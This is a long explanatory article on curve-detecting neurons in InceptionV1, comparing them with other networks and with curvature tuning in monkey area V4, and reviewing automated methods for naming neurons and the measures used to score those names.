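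| Response | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's curve response before the block | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| output of the curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| first mode plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ten idealized neurons (calculated) | 84 | 15 | 0 | 0.6 |
| ten neurons with narrower responses (calculated) | 66 | 28 | 6 | 0.3 |

The second and third modes in the block are hundreds of times stronger than in the noise baseline. They can't come from the block switching on and off, because it was active at every orientation, so its output was a linear function of its input. The modes are real properties of InceptionV1's response, and they are stronger than they appear in the block.

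However, the baseline is easy to beat. The researchers tested 1,800 orientations, 0.2° apart, and the noise varied independently from one orientation to the next, so its variance was spread thinly over hundreds of modes. Any response that changes smoothly with orientation has most of its variance in the first few modes.

A more serious limitation is that the measured percentages don't distinguish a continuous code from a family of overlapping detectors, because such a family is itself a continuous code. In the calculated rows, ten separate neurons with ordinary bell-shaped responses also produce a second mode, and a third if the responses are narrow enough, and their joint activity traces the same kind of loops. It would be better to use the ten neurons' measured tuning curves as the baseline and check whether the block contains anything they don't predict.

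Gurnee and colleagues explain how the higher modes might help a network tell similar curves apart. On a plain circle, the activations for two curves 36° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.81, which makes it hard for a later neuron to respond to one and not the other. With the first four modes in the proportions found in the curve block, the similarity falls to about 0.45. The circle becomes a rippled loop that passes through more dimensions and keeps neighbouring orientations further apart. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Olah had already predicted such ripples, and Gorton had observed them in InceptionV1's curve features.

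Ripples also limit how much simpler the new description is than the original ten dimensions, one for each neuron. Each mode takes up two dimensions, so the first three modes need six and account for 89% of the variance, while the first four need eight and account for 96%. In DINOv3, a newer image network, the same researchers found that blocks of two to four dimensions described the activations most compactly. Blocks of that size would probably cut the curve manifold into pieces again.

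### Whether the number ten belongs to the network

Each method in this section could have returned only some of the possible answers, because the structure it finds depends partly on the kind of unit it is designed to detect and on settings the researcher chooses.

| Method | Unit | Result for curves | Chosen by the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| studying neurons | one neuron | ten curve detectors and some double curve detectors | which neurons count as curve detectors |
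| sparse autoencoder | one direction | the known orientations and several missing ones | number of features, strength of the penalty |
| group crosscoder | a direction and its rotated and mirrored versions | families of related features | which rotations and reflections to include |
| block-sparse featurizer | a group of directions | one block for all orientations | size of the blocks, number active at once |

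In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Olah proposes a way to decide between such descriptions. Any manifold can be described as a collection of one-dimensional features, but a single multidimensional feature is more natural if the values between those features also mean something. For example, a model representing midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence for a continuous feature. Curves meet this condition because the neurons' activations change gradually as a curve rotates, and intermediate orientations produce intermediate patterns.

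Olah also asks whether some set of one-dimensional features is a particularly natural way to describe the manifold. For InceptionV1, there is a good argument that the neurons are such a set, because ReLU and max-pooling act on each neuron separately. Rotating the layer's axes would preserve the manifold's shape but change the results of these operations. The ten neurons are therefore real parts of the computation, which the directions of an SAE or a block need not be. The count of ten is harder to justify, because it leaves out neurons such as 359 that also carry curve information.

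Ten is a fair count of the curve detector neurons in mixed3b, but a poor estimate of how many orientations the layer can distinguish, because orientation is better described as continuous. The missing detectors are therefore evidence that the layer contains information about their orientations, but not that the network has a separate mechanism for each one.

An intervention could show whether later layers use the continuous code, but *Structuring Sparsity* includes interventions only on SDXL, an image generator. Setting a block for pretzels to different values while the model generated a picture changed how the pretzels looked. The researchers did not remove or alter the curve block in InceptionV1, so its role in classification is untested.

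Gurnee and colleagues altered the activity that represents character counts in Claude. When they removed the six-dimensional space that contained the counts, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activity for one count with the average activity for another, they changed whether the model started a new line. In InceptionV1, researchers could replace the pattern for a curve at 36° with the pattern for one at 50° and check whether neurons in mixed4a responded as they do to a real curve at 50°. They could compare this with the effect of raising only the single neuron whose preferred orientation is closest to 50°.

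The curve block has drawn little public debate so far. In a short forum discussion of *Structuring Sparsity*, one commenter agreed that SAEs ignore the internal geometry of features but objected that the new method still fits a dictionary to activations. The commenter would prefer to read the manifold directly from the weights.

The Circuits group had already done part of this for curves. It found rotational symmetry in the weights, as one would expect if the network treats orientation as a position on a circle, and this evidence doesn't depend on a sparsity penalty or a block size. But the symmetry is only approximate, and it concerns the connections into the curve neurons. The same analysis of the weights from mixed3b to mixed4a would show whether the next layer also treats orientation this way.

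## Curve detectors in other networks and in brains

Most of the detailed evidence about curve neurons comes from InceptionV1, so they could be specific to that network. Olah and colleagues instead proposed that similar features, connected by similar circuits, form in different networks trained on different tasks. They call this hypothesis universality.

The extent of universality affects how useful the work on InceptionV1 is. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of visual features and look up a new network's neurons in it. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important networks one by one and start again whenever those networks change.

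### The evidence from 2020

Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors from four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported the same few low-level features in networks trained on Places365. The Places365 networks are more informative because they learned from different photographs and named scenes instead of objects.

The researchers called this evidence anecdotal, since they had not compared networks systematically. It is more convincing than that word suggests because curve neurons in many networks share a preference for short perpendicular lines, known as combing, which nobody simply looking for curves would have expected to find.

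### Matching neurons between networks

A more systematic approach is to run the same pictures through two networks and look for neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues warn that such neurons may still be detecting different things, such as fur in one network and dogs' bodies in the other. Suppose 60 of 1,000 image patches contain fur, and 50 of those 60 show a dog. If one neuron fires for all 60 and the other only for the 50 with dogs, their activations have a correlation of 0.91, and they differ only on the ten patches with fur but no dog.

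Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for matches among eight networks. Five of these analyse pictures: three versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, and two vision transformers. The other three generate pictures from random numbers. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 pictures, ran these through the other networks, and stretched the grids of activations to the same size. For each pair of neurons they then calculated

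r = Σ (a − ā)(b − b̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (b − b̄)² )

Here a and b are the two neurons' activations at the same position in the same picture, ā and b̄ are their means, and the sums run over all pictures and positions. Including positions makes the comparison stricter. A nose neuron and an ear neuron might both fire in every picture of a dog, but they would fire in different positions.

The researchers kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches. To find features shared by several networks, they looked for generator neurons that had a partner in every other network. After they grouped near-duplicates, about 50 shared concepts typically remained, including contours, shading, the colour red and animals' noses.

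The five-best rule sets no minimum correlation, so the most strongly correlated pair in any two networks would pass, even if the correlation were weak. Requiring partners in several networks makes chance matches less likely. But some of the lists come from pictures of a single kind, such as one breed of dog. All the fur in those pictures belongs to dogs, so a neuron that responds to fur could still be matched with one that responds to dogs.

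Dravid and colleagues have some evidence that the matches are useful. When they used matched neurons to help a generator recreate 5,000 photographs, the signal-to-noise ratio of the results rose from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. They could also transfer a dog's pose to a generated cat.

Contours are the closest of these concepts to curves, but a contour neuron might respond to any outline, straight or bent. Plotting the matched neurons' responses to drawn arcs would show whether they respond specifically to curves. Matching single neurons also misses features that a network spreads over several neurons, as InceptionV1 does with some curve orientations. One remedy is to train one sparse autoencoder on several networks together, giving each feature in a shared dictionary a direction in every network. However, such training can bias the autoencoder toward reusing a feature that fits one of the networks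 only roughly.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and lets each patch take in information from all the others. An arc that fills the 91-pixel receptive field of a curve neuron in mixed3b would cross five or six patches. The transformer has no 5 × 5 grid of weights to combine them, so finding curve features there would be stronger evidence of universality than finding them in another convolutional network.

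The evidence so far is limited. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matches neurons between transformers that generate images and transformers trained to match images with captions, in pairs of up to about four billion parameters each. This extends the evidence for shared features to much larger models, but the evidence is not specific to curves. The work on residual replacement models is more relevant because it plots radial tuning curves for a vision transformer. The new manifolds that *Structuring Sparsity* highlights in the transformer DINOv3 represent lighting and shadows.

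### Curvature in a monkey's visual cortex

Monkey brains are a more independent test than a second network because they aren't trained on ImageNet. The relevant area is V4, midway between the primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to edges, and the inferotemporal cortex, where some respond to faces or hands. According to Pasupathy (2006), the first experiments found that V4 neurons are tuned to the orientation and sharpness of single curves and angles.

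Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, then tested whole shapes. They combined points, bulges and hollows into 366 closed outlines, including teardrops, crescents and stars, and flashed each for half a second while a monkey looked at a small spot. Of 409 neurons in two monkeys, they selected 222 that responded to curves, angles or similar shapes in a quick test, and completed the experiment with 109 of these. The results therefore can't show how common such neurons are in V4.

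None of the 109 neurons responded to only one type of overall shape. One fired for crescents, triangles and teardrops, provided that they had a point at the lower left. The researchers described each piece of an outline by its curvature c, from −1 for a sharp notch through 0 for a straight edge to 1 for a sharp point, and by its angle φ around the shape's centre. They predicted a neuron's response from whichever piece p fitted its preferences best:

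r = max_p [ k · exp(−(c_p − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(φ_p − μ_φ)² / 2σ_φ²) ]

Here μ_c and μ_φ are the preferred curvature and position, σ_c and σ_φ set how selective the neuron is for each, and k is its maximum response. For the neuron that preferred sharp points at the lower left, μ_c was 1.0, σ_c was 0.42, μ_φ was about 230° and σ_φ was about 27°. The formula predicts 99% of the maximum response for a sharp point at 225°, 83% for a rounded bulge in the same place (c = 0.75), and 18% for a sharp point at 180°.

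These predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the neuron's actual responses. The correlation rose to 0.82 when the researchers included the curvature of the neighbouring pieces. A model based only on edge orientation reached 0.25. Most neurons fitted less well, with a median correlation of 0.46, or 0.57 with neighbouring pieces, so curvature and position explained between a fifth and a third of the variation in a typical neuron's responses. Some of the remaining variation was noise, because each shape appeared only three to five times.

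Many V4 neurons preferred sharp points, whereas InceptionV1's curve neurons respond less as a curve sharpens into a corner. V4 neurons' responses also depend on where a curve is on an object. For example, the top of a disc and a rounded notch in the underside of a block are both arches. An InceptionV1 neuron that prefers arches would probably respond to both, since its response seems to depend little on which side of the curve the object is on. In Pasupathy and Connor's terms, the first is a bulge at the top and the second is a hollow at the bottom, and a V4 neuron tuned to one should not respond to the other.

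In most of the shapes the researchers used, a curve's position and the direction it faced varied together. To separate the two, they showed 29 neurons teardrops whose point varied in both. For 23 of the neurons, the placement that drew the strongest response shifted as the point turned, in the direction that kept the tip in about the same position relative to the shape's centre. The label "curve detector" would therefore leave out much of what these neurons respond to.

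Sakai and colleagues (2024) found a similar complication with contours from natural images. Many V4 neurons were tuned to two or more properties at once, such as curvature and how far the contour closes around a point.

Curvature neurons in V4 are also clustered. *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* (Tang, Song and colleagues, 2020) used optical imaging to find patches less than a millimetre across whose neurons respond more strongly to curved contours than to straight ones. This resembles the clustering of curve neurons in one branch of InceptionV1, though neighbouring neurons in V4 still differed considerably in their shape tuning.

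### Reading a shape from many neurons

If V4 neurons describe parts of an outline, their combined activity should describe the whole. Pasupathy and Connor (2002), in *Population coding of shape in area V4*, let each neuron vote for its preferred curvature and position, with a weight equal to its response:

P(c, φ) = Σ r_i · G_i(c, φ) / Σ G_i(c, φ)

Here r_i is neuron i's response to the shape, and G_i is a smooth bump centred on that neuron's preferred combination. Dividing by the second sum corrects for combinations that many neurons prefer. P can have several peaks, one for each prominent part of the outline, whereas adding up arrows for ten curve neurons gives a single orientation.

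The researchers did this for 49 shapes, found three to eight peaks for each, and drew approximate outlines from them. The median error was about 4° in position and 0.07 in curvature, on a scale where the shapes ranged from −0.3 to 1. These errors account for misplaced peaks but not missing ones. The drawings also made gentle bulges too sharp. The researchers had estimated the neurons' preferences from responses to these same shapes.

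The 109 neurons covered the possible combinations unevenly, so the researchers added seven rotated copies of each, assuming that V4 contains similar neurons for other positions. This is plausible because the preferred positions in the sample were spread about evenly around the circle. In InceptionV1, one can check directly whether a neuron has rotated versions.

### Testing AlexNet and V4 with the same shapes

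Pospisil and colleagues used these shapes on AlexNet partly to compare the network with V4. The median fit of the curvature model was somewhat better in most AlexNet layers than in V4, but neurons in a brain respond differently each time they are shown the same shape. After a correction for this noise, the median was higher in V4 than in any layer of AlexNet.

In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, but none reached the trained network's highest correlations. The best fits therefore depend on training as well as the network's design. But those untrained units still exceeded the uncorrected V4 median of 0.46, so a moderate fit is weak evidence that a system has learned to detect curvature. Even a good fit can be misleading, as with the AlexNet neuron that seemed to prefer sharp points but responded to lines in photographs.

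*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* reports how 249 AlexNet units that prefer curved patches to straight ones responded to images representing what neurons in different brain areas prefer. For one monkey, the units' average response was 0.10 standard deviations above the mean for V4 images, 0.02 above it for inferotemporal images, and 0.12 below it for images from earlier areas. These differences are small, but they agree with the view that curvature is especially prominent in V4.

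### Small models of single neurons

Researchers can study a V4 neuron by building a model of it, since they can't read the neuron's weights as they can InceptionV1's. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a model of V4 with 60 million parameters, then compressed it into models with about 12,000 parameters each and comparable accuracy.

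For their 2023 preprint, the researchers recorded responses to about 78,000 images in three monkeys and trained the large model on them. They then trained a small five-layer network for each neuron to reproduce the large model's predictions for 12 million photographs. Finally, they removed filters that contributed little, until accuracy had fallen by 5%. The median compact model had 164 filters. Excluding noise, the compact models explained 55% of the variation in a typical neuron's responses, compared with 60% for the large model and 45% for predictions based directly on ResNet-50.

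The researchers also computed images that strongly excited the compact models and showed the images to monkeys in later sessions. The real neurons responded about 2.5 times as strongly to these images as to random photographs. The test was demanding because the models had to predict responses to images unlike their training images.

One compact model detected small dots by adding up the outputs of four filters in its third layer, each of which detected the curve at one corner of a dot. The next layer did the addition. Suppose each filter contributes 1 and the threshold is 2. For a small dot, the four outputs overlap in one place and give 4 − 2 = 2. For a large dot, they fall in four separate places, and each gives max(0, 1 − 2) = 0. Two other filters suppressed the response to large edges. InceptionV1 also builds circle detectors from curves, but the compact model depends on the overlap to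 distinguish small dots from large ones.

The mechanism is so far a hypothesis about the real neuron. The compact models are also not fully independent evidence that brains and image classifiers converge, because the large model used to train them took its input from ResNet-50, a network trained to recognise objects.

### Similar responses from different calculations

Researchers have found curve-sensitive neurons in several networks and in monkeys, which makes it less likely that they invented the concept and read it into InceptionV1. The obvious explanation is that curves help in recognising things in natural images. The task a network is trained on may matter too. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared 23 networks trained on different tasks and found that those trained to classify by meaning best predicted V4's responses.

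The agreement is still partly a product of the experiments, because researchers who draw curved shapes and describe the responses in terms of curvature are likely to find some tuning to curvature. Pasupathy and Connor point out that other descriptions of shape might fit V4 better. They did compare curvature with edge orientation, which fit much worse. Oleskiw and colleagues (2014) tested another alternative on the same 109 neurons and found that it missed important features of the data.

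Similar responses also don't imply similar calculations. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* builds curvature responses from model cells that respond less to long lines than to short ones, and compares the results with 75 of Pasupathy and Connor's neurons. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* reports that VisNet, a model of the visual system, learned similar tuning to curvature and position. Both models can produce responses like those in V4 without needing InceptionV1's arcs of positive weights and opposing negative weights.

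Olah and colleagues therefore set a higher standard for universal circuits, which requires researchers to find matching features in several layers of different networks and check that the same pattern of weights connects them. For curves, this would mean looking for those arcs of weights in AlexNet or VGG19, which is feasible because every weight is available.

One proposed test in brains is to use a network to predict a feature that neuroscientists have not yet found. Curve detectors can't be used for this because neuroscientists had studied curvature in V4 long before the Circuits project began. A better candidate is the high-low frequency detector, which responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and coarse patterns on the other.

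## Naming neurons automatically and testing the names

A table of features covering many networks would need names for thousands of neurons, and naming neurons by hand is slow. The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 neurons. If ten of them took three months, the rest would take about 26 years at the same rate. The Circuits group sorted all of these neurons into families by hand, but it spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons and considered many of the families little more than convenient groupings. The last stage of ResNet-50 alone has another 2,048 neurons. Researchers have therefore written programs to name neurons, and have had to work out how to tell good names from bad ones.

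### Matching neurons with labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced what may have been the first program for naming neurons in image networks. The program treats each neuron as a tool for outlining one concept in pictures, and measures how closely the neuron's outlines match those people have drawn.

The human outlines come from Broden, a set of images that the researchers assembled from five existing collections. Its labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

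For each neuron, the program works as follows:

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the neuron's activation at every position.
2. It finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. It enlarges each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image, filling in values between neighbouring positions.
4. It marks every pixel where the enlarged activation reaches the threshold. The marked pixels form the neuron's mask.
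5. It compares the mask with the pixels that have each concept label.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Here M is the neuron's mask in one image, L is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The sums run over all images that have at least one label from the concept's category, such as "part" or "colour".

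Suppose a neuron's masks cover 10,000 pixels in total, the label "wheel" covers 30,000, and 4,000 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 10,000 + 30,000 − 4,000 = 36,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000 / 36,000, or about 0.11. The neuron receives the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. If no other concept scores higher, this neuron counts as a wheel detector, even though 60% of its mask lies outside wheels. An overlap of about 1,540 pixels, or 15% of the mask, would have been enough to pass the threshold.

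To check the labels, the researchers used an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk 15 strongly activating patches for each neuron and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. For neurons that people had already managed to describe, the workers accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. They accepted 82% and 91% of the human-written descriptions for the same layers. The researchers attributed the low figure for automatic labels in the first layer to Broden's limited choice of colours and textures.

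Network Dissection also produced evidence that single neurons are more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of the space defined by the fifth layer's 256 neurons, so that each new unit was a mixture of all of them. The rotated layer contained the same information, because the next layer could undo the rotation. But the number of different concepts that its units matched fell by 80%. If every direction in the space were equally meaningful, the number should have stayed about the same.

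### Why curve neurons received the wrong labels

In mixed3b, Network Dissection found only weak matches for many neurons that appeared to the Circuits group to detect curves, boundaries or eyes. The matching concept was often an object that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. For neuron 372, the match was "cat", although the neuron appears to detect whiskers oriented to the left.

The main reason is that Broden has no category for shapes. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron won't score well if Broden lacks the concept it detects. But such a neuron can still score above 0.04 for a concept that often appears alongside the right one, and so get a wrong label, which is worse than no label. In AlexNet, for example, a neuron that people had described as "horizontal lines" was labeled "crosswalk".

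Adding "curve" to Broden would have solved only part of the problem. When the researchers merged labels from the five collections, they dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top". If they had treated curves the same way, all ten curve neurons would have received the same label, although they detect curves in different orientations.

IoU also works poorly for thin shapes. Suppose an annotator marks an arc 60 pixels long with a line 3 pixels wide, and a neuron's mask is a square 24 pixels wide in the middle of the arc. The arc covers 180 pixels, the mask covers 576, and they share about 72. The IoU is therefore 72 / 684, or about 0.11, even though the neuron has detected the curve.

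Freiesleben criticises the threshold of 0.04 as surprisingly low and points out that the researchers don't justify it. Even the best examples they show reach an IoU of only about 0.3. An IoU of 0.3 is a closer match than it sounds, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share 46% of their area. The mask's size also limits the score. The mask covers about 0.5% of the total area, so a neuron that fires only on sky would score at most about 0.1 if sky covered 5% of the pixels.

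The criticism of the threshold itself is harder to answer, because two regions of equal size reach an IoU of 0.04 when they share less than 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that a different threshold would change the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks rank against each other. This supports their main purpose, which was to compare networks, but it's no reason to trust the label of a particular neuron.

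### Combining labels with AND, OR and NOT

A single label can't describe a polysemantic neuron such as 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) therefore has the program combine Broden's labels into logical formulas, such as "cat OR car", and search for the one with the highest IoU. The formulas can also correct a label that is too narrow. One apparent bullring detector turned out to respond to fields in general. The researchers got the 31% figure for neurons that respond to unrelated concepts by inspecting such formulas by hand.

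There are far too many formulas to try them all. The program uses a beam search, which starts with the best single labels, extends each by one more concept, keeps the few best results and repeats. This can miss the best formula if its first half scores badly. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give an example with a neuron and three concepts at six positions, which is small enough to check by hand:

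| | Where it is present (1) or absent (0) | IoU with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| neuron | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | |
| A | 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 0.40 |
| B AND A | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.67 |
| C AND NOT A | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0.33 |
| (C AND NOT A) OR B | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 0.75 |

A search that kept only the best candidate at each step would choose B, then "B AND A", after which adding C would lower the score. It would never reach the best formula, because "C AND NOT A" has a lower score than any single concept. Real searches keep several candidates, but they can still miss the best formula for the same reason.

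La Rosa and Gilpin designed an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length. For each unfinished formula, it calculates the highest IoU that any continuation could reach, and it discards the formula only if that limit is below the best score found so far. They found that when concepts overlapped in the images, 10–40% of the formulas from earlier beam searches were not the best.

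A better search still can't find a word that isn't in the vocabulary. For a curve neuron, the best formula might be a long list of round things joined by OR. That formula would be accurate on many photographs, but the reader would still have to guess that roundness matters.

### Open vocabularies and written descriptions

*CLIP-Dissect* removed the need for labelled pixels. It relies on CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with captions, which turns an image x and a text t into lists of numbers E_I(x) and E_T(t). How well the text fits the image is then

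s(x, t) = cos(E_I(x), E_T(t))

The program can calculate how well any word fits any photograph. It chooses the word whose fit across a set of photographs best matches the neuron's activations. The vocabulary can be, for example, a list of 3,000 common words, and a researcher could easily add "arch" or "curve" to it.

The drawback is that the program no longer uses the activation's position within the photograph, which matters a great deal for curves. A photograph of a plate contains curves at every orientation, so all ten curve neurons fire somewhere in it, and comparing whole photographs can hardly distinguish a neuron for arches from one for bowls. The Circuits group avoided this problem by using patches the size of the receptive field.

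Other programs write a description instead of choosing one from a list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced the first, MILAN, a small captioning network trained on human descriptions. It summarises the 15 images that most activate a neuron. For a ResNet neuron that a person had described as "curvatures of different objects", MILAN wrote "The edges of objects". For an AlexNet neuron, the person wrote "horizontal lines" and MILAN wrote "Diagonal lines". Both answers are close, but they miss the bend or the orientation, the properties that define a curve detector. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), a later program, uses a large pretrained model to describe image crops and a language model to summarise the descriptions.

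All of these programs depend mainly on the strongest activations, which can suggest a misleading label. Oikarinen and Weng proposed Linear Explanations to cover the whole range. Each neuron receives a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts its activation for an image x:

s(x) = Σ w_i · P(c_i | x)

Here P(c_i | x) is the probability that concept c_i is present in the image. It can come from existing labels or from SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP. The program fits the weights w_i to the neuron's activations on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a list by adding one concept at a time, until adding another would help little or the list reaches ten. The explanation of neuron 136 in ResNet-50 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

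Weighted sums suit curve neurons because they can express weak responses. One neuron's explanation might be 100 × upward curve + 20 × horizontal line. The second term would account for the neuron's small response to straight edges, which anyone using a single name has to ignore or treat as a mistake. But the program would need to estimate whether an upward curve is present at a particular position, and SigLIP rates whole images instead.

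### Programs that test their own guesses

The Circuits group looked at photographs and also drew new stimuli to test its labels. MAIA, an agent from 2024, automates this kind of testing. It is a language model that can also interpret images, and it writes code to run experiments on a neuron. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses such an agent, publishes its agent's instructions. The agent can retrieve the photographs that most activate the neuron, generate images from a written prompt, edit an existing image and measure the neuron's response to the result. It is told to prefer small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and to revise its hypotheses after each. After 25 rounds, it is prompted to stop and give a description and a short label.

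An agent like this could in principle avoid the mistake of naming 3b:379 after clocks. It could edit a photograph of a clock to give it a square rim and generate an image of a round plate with no numerals. If the neuron stopped firing for the square clock but still fired for the plate, the agent would have evidence that the neuron responds to the curve rather than the clock. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor to MAIA that can reuse results from earlier experiments, which makes longer investigations easier.

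The agent MAIA was expensive and unreliable when Oikarinen and colleagues tested it with the language model GPT-4o. Naming 100 neurons cost about $65 in ResNet-50 and $116 in a vision transformer, and MAIA failed to describe between 10 and 20 neurons in each network on the first attempt. The open models they tried instead of GPT-4o often couldn't write working code. Newer models are far better than all of these, so the failures are weak evidence against using agents to name neurons.

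*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet labels, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. A language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also tries to generalize the three best concepts. The highest-scoring concept becomes the neuron's name.

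For one neuron, the first scoreboard included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting". About a quarter of the final names came from the language model rather than from the initial labels. On *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that also generates pictures from each name, LINE had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for DnD. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the named concept activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control image does.

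Ji and colleagues use generated pictures to reject bad names. Select-Hypothesize-Verify first discards neurons whose strongest activations don't stand out clearly from their typical ones. It takes the 20 best photographs for each remaining neuron, crops them to the active region, sorts the crops into groups and uses CLIP to propose names for each group. Finally, it generates pictures of each proposed concept and calculates

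activation rate = (generated pictures above the threshold) / (all generated pictures)

The threshold is the level that only 1% of ordinary photographs exceed. For neuron 162 of ResNet-18, pictures of "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, and pictures of "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26. The program would therefore keep the first name and drop the second.

In ResNet-50, the names from Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this gap arises because Ji and colleagues discard names with a below-average activation rate and then average over the rest. Without this verification step, their average was 73%. The remaining lead of 15 percentage points is more informative, though it still partly reflects their choosing neurons that are easier to name.

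### Recall, precision and IoU for a name

By 2025, researchers were judging names by so many measures that their results were hard to compare. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) that nearly all of these measures compare the neuron's activation on each image with the presence of the named concept in that image. The measures differ in how they make this comparison, which images they include and who decides whether the concept is present.

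Suppose a neuron fires on three of ten image patches, the only three with an upward curve. The name "upward curve" fits those three patches. "Curve" fits them and three others. "Clock" fits only two of the three.

| Name | Patches it fits | Of these, patches where the neuron fires | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upward curve | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| curve | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
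| clock | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the name as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. Recall is therefore the share of the neuron's firings that the name fits, and precision is the share of patches fitting the name on which the neuron fires. The two terms swap when people ask how good a neuron is at finding curves, because the neuron's firing is then treated as the prediction. IoU here counts patches rather than pixels. For "curve", the neuron fires on three of the patches that fit the name, and six patches either fit the name, make the neuron fire, or both, so the IoU is 3 / 6.

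"Curve" gets a perfect recall score although it is too general, and "clock" gets a perfect precision score although it is too specific. Only IoU identifies the right name. But IoU also ranks "clock" above "curve", although most people would consider "curve" the more accurate description of what the neuron detects. Correlation ranks them the same way, at 0.76 for "clock" and 0.53 for "curve". A name scores well on these measures if it matches the neuron's activations on the test images, whatever the reason for the match.

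More varied images would change the ranking. Suppose we add ten patches with upward curves on plates, arches and wheels, and the neuron fires on all of them. "Clock" now fits only 2 of the 13 patches that make the neuron fire, so its IoU falls to 0.15. "Curve" fits 16 patches, 13 of which make the neuron fire, so its IoU rises to 0.81. A name's score therefore depends on the images used to test it.

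### Removing and adding labels

To find out which measures are reliable, Oikarinen and colleagues damaged the labels of the right concept. In the missing-labels test, they deleted each label with a probability of one half, as if the name had become too specific. In the extra-labels test, they added labels to random images until there were about twice as many, as if the name had become too general. A good measure should give the damaged concept a lower score in both cases. To pass, the score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They applied the tests to real neurons from vision and language models, and to simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

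The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell:

| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
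| area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Of the 18 measures tested, only the last five in the table passed. The F1-score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and always ranks names in the same order as IoU.

Most failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 patches contain an upward curve and a neuron fires on exactly those ten. If half the curve labels are missing, the labels and the neuron disagree on five patches. Accuracy, the share of patches on which they agree, falls from 1 to 0.9995, which is too little to notice. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 because it excludes the thousands of patches that have no curve label and don't make the neuron fire.

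Even a good measure can become unreliable if researchers choose the wrong images. Many studies save money by testing a name on a mixture of strongly activating and random images. With this sampling, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of neurons. When half the images in a set strongly activate the neuron, the set contains few images that could show that a name is too general.

Passing both tests is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient. The researchers therefore also tested each measure on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, to see whether it scored the correct name higher than incorrect ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1. IoU and the F1-score reached 0.81, and recall 0.67.

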